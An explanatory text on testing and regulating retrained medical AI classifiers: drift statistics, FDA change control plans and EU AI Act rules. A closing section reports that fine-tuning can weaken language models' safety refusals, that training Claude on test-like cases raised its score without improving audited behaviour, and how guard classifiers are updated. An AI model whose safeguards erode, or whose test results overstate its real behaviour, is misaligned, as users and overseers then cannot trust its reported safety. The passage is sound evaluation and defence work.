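Pathologists can find the problem only by checking answers the hospital has already accepted. Suppose they check ten random patches each working day, or 250 in five weeks. At the old error rate, they would expect 12 or 13 errors and have about a 5% chance of finding 19 or more. At the new rate, they would expect 22 and have about a 77% chance of finding at least 19. If the hospital classifies 2,000 patches a day, the classifier would make almost 1,900 extra errors in those five weeks. Finding the problem would take longer if the sampled patches came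 from only a few slides, because errors on the same slide tend to occur together.

A hospital that already suspected the dark nuclei were causing errors would need only about five labels to check. At an error rate of 80%, at least three of the five answers would be wrong 94% of the time, compared with about one time in 900 at an error rate of 5%. So it makes sense to check some patches that look unusual, and others at random to catch errors on patches that look ordinary. Labels from referred cases can't replace these checks, because only low-confidence answers are referred.

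An excess of referrals is easier to notice, because the hospital can count them without any labels. At Heidelberg, the brain-tumour classifier Hetairos refers 30 of every 100 cases. An outside hospital expecting that rate would instead see 45, which would rarely happen by chance because the standard deviation is about 4.6 referrals. The 15 extra molecular tests would cost about €6,000.

The danger is that the hospital might lower the confidence threshold to shorten the queue. Hetairos was right on only 45% of low-confidence cases at outside hospitals, so accepting 15 such answers per 100 cases without a test would add about eight errors.

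### Lost abilities and gradual drift

A fine-tuned network can fail in the same ways as a fixed one, and it may also have lost some of what the original network learned. Before deploying the new version, a hospital can check for such losses by running both networks on stored cases with known diagnoses.

This works only with enough cases of the affected kind. Suppose the old network caught 90% of a rare type of tumour and the new one catches 80%. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm, about 70 cases would give a three-in-four chance of detecting the drop. If one patient in a hundred has this type and the hospital sees 100 patients a week, collecting 70 new cases would take more than a year. Using archived cases avoids the wait, but archives can also have few cases of rare conditions. Khan and colleagues had only ten pneumonia cases from their Korean hospital.

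A network that updates itself can pass a test on Monday and have different weights by Tuesday. Suppose it classifies N cases a day and its error rate rises by g each day. After k days it has made about

N × g × k² / 2

extra errors. With 200 cases a day and a rise of one percentage point a day, this comes to 25 extra errors after five days and 400 after 20. Testing a quarter as often therefore lets through 16 times as many. Real failures may be more sudden. If the network collapses to one class, for instance, the share of answers in each class may reveal it before the next scheduled test.

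These tests can reuse the same stored cases, so frequent testing requires no new labels. The operator should run them on a frozen copy of the network, because the live network would adapt to the test cases. But stored cases show only whether the network still handles old slides. To check its accuracy on this week's slides, the hospital needs new labels, and the weights will have changed again by the time pathologists supply them.

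That delay makes self-updating networks the hardest to use safely where errors are serious. The other two approaches are closer in safety. Keeping the weights fixed introduces no new faults, and is safer as long as checks show that the accepted answers are still accurate. If the checks reveal a kind of case that the classifier gets confidently wrong, the hospital can refer all such cases to its reviewers. If there are too many for them to handle, fine-tuning is better, provided that somebody tests the new version on both old and new cases.

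### Planning to retrain a medical device

A retrained network differs from the one a regulator reviewed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including diagnostic software, before companies can sell them. A company normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness.

A December 2022 law created an alternative, the **predetermined change control plan**, in which the company describes its intended changes in advance and the FDA reviews them together with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved device then needs no further application if it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

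The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. These plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in a public briefing (FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025). An earlier version of the recommendations (2024) has the same three parts and explains them in detail. The August 2025 update removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy, according to the trade newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025).

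In its plan, the company should list a few specific changes that it can test. Suitable ones include retraining on new data of the same type from the same patient population, and accepting images from additional makes of scanner. The company should also state how often it will update the classifier and whether all customers will get the same version. If hospitals will get their own versions, it should specify which local conditions justify a change. A company selling the tumour classifier could therefore propose to fine-tune it for hospitals with unfamiliar stains, but not to give it a new medical purpose.

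In the protocol, the company explains how it will collect data, retrain the network, test it and release the result. It should also say what would trigger retraining, such as a measured drift in the data. The test cases should stay separate from the training data and generally come from several sites that supplied none of it. The company sets the pass marks in advance and should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent previous version.

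Comparing each version with the original as well as the previous version limits how far performance can decline over several updates. Suppose the original finds 90% of tumours, and each update may lower that figure by at most five percentage points. If the company compared each version only with the previous one, three updates could lower the detection rate to 75%. If every version must also be within five points of the original, the rate can't fall below 85%.

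The number of test cases matters too. Suppose the company has to show with 95% confidence that a new version finds at least 85% of tumours. If it finds 91 out of 100, the lower confidence limit is

0.91 − 1.645 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 100) ≈ 0.86

so it passes. If it finds 88 out of 100, the limit is 0.83 and it fails. If it finds 352 out of 400, which is also 88%, the limit is just above 0.85 and it passes. A company with few test cases may therefore have to hold back a version that is good enough.

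Reusing a test set makes it more likely that an unsafe version will pass by chance. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent bias when they reuse test data, how they will check high-risk groups of patients, and whether an improvement in one measure hides a decline in another. Khan and colleagues' fine-tuned X-ray network could have met an approval rule based only on average accuracy, even though it no longer detected any pneumonia.

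In the impact assessment, the company compares the device with and without each change and describes the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias. It should also consider how the changes interact and what their combined effect is. For example, two changes that each cause a few more false alarms might be acceptable separately but not together.

If a retrained version follows the plan and meets its targets, the company can release it without a new application. The company documents the change, updates the labelling and tells users about any difference in performance. If the version misses its targets and the company can't resolve the failure, the company records this and does not release it.

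The FDA illustrates the limits with a hypothetical device that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms if sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. A version that achieves this can go straight to hospitals. Another retrained version can predict instability before it begins. The company needs a new application to market that ability, because the plan did not include it or any way to test it. Departing from a plan would generally make the device unlawful to sell.

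Few companies have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes research by Dabek and colleagues on 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan. Of these plans, 83% reported a protocol and 72% an impact assessment. The researchers call the low use a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and say the barriers are still unidentified. Their figures don't show whether devices with plans perform better or cause less harm.

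### Locked and continuously learning devices

A **locked** device does not change during use. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked. A company can still retrain a locked device, as long as the weights stay the same between releases. The FDA describes a device that changes once a year or less as primarily locked. A fine-tuned tumour classifier with frozen weights would therefore be locked, like the original.

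In a **continuously learning** device, software makes updates without a person reviewing each one. Test-time adaptation works this way. The FDA will consider plans that include automatic updates, but notes that they add complexity and suggests that companies set limits on them. For the tumour classifier, the software could restore the original weights if the share of patches labelled "tumour" moved outside an agreed range. It would also have to run the tests itself, because nobody could manually review a version that exists for only one batch.

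Both kinds of device need monitoring after release. The FDA asks companies how they would detect a decline in performance for particular groups of patients, how they would track misdiagnoses that don't meet the criteria for an adverse event, and whether they could return a device to an earlier version. Under the guidance, companies propose how often to check, which largely determines how many errors a drifting network makes before anybody notices.

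A new calibration temperature or referral threshold can alter which patients a pathologist sees, so it could count as a significant change and require regulatory review even if the weights stay fixed.

### Developments in 2026 and the European rules

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included plans to finalise guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general, not just those with AI.

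Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes new advice from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which aims to make the rules for software more consistent between countries.

A company may sell a model that interprets both images and text, expecting hospitals to fine-tune it on their own data. According to The FDA Group, a petition to the FDA asks whether such a model is itself a device that needs clearance or approval, and whether it counts as a finished device or a component. The answers matter to hospitals that want to fine-tune a network themselves.

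The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. After a "substantial modification", high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, need a new conformity assessment to check that they meet the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

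For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in the documentation for the original assessment do not count as substantial. Like the FDA's approach, this makes prior planning and assessment more important than whether the weights change. Medical devices must also comply with the EU's separate device regulations. The Act's high-risk rules for medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

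### Fine-tuning and safety training in language models

Fine-tuning can make a language model lose behaviour it showed in earlier tests, much as it can with a medical classifier. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a customer who fine-tunes one for another task may unintentionally weaken those refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model both became more likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data. The effect was smaller than with data chosen to weaken the safeguards. Both models are now old, so these results do not show how large the effect is in current ones.

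A company can check for this loss before release by repeating the original safety tests on the fine-tuned model, but passing them may not be enough, especially if the training used similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. This training improved Claude's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits.

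Training that was less direct worked better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

The problem persists in alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character, for example, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer therefore needs tests that differ in kind from the training cases, because held-out cases of the same kind would show only that the model had not memorised the training cases.

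Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and update a guard classifier, a separate model that screens incoming requests. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) found that a guard fine-tuned on a few new examples of misuse and machine-generated variants blocked more misuse than a guard shown such examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning only minimally increased refusals of harmless requests.
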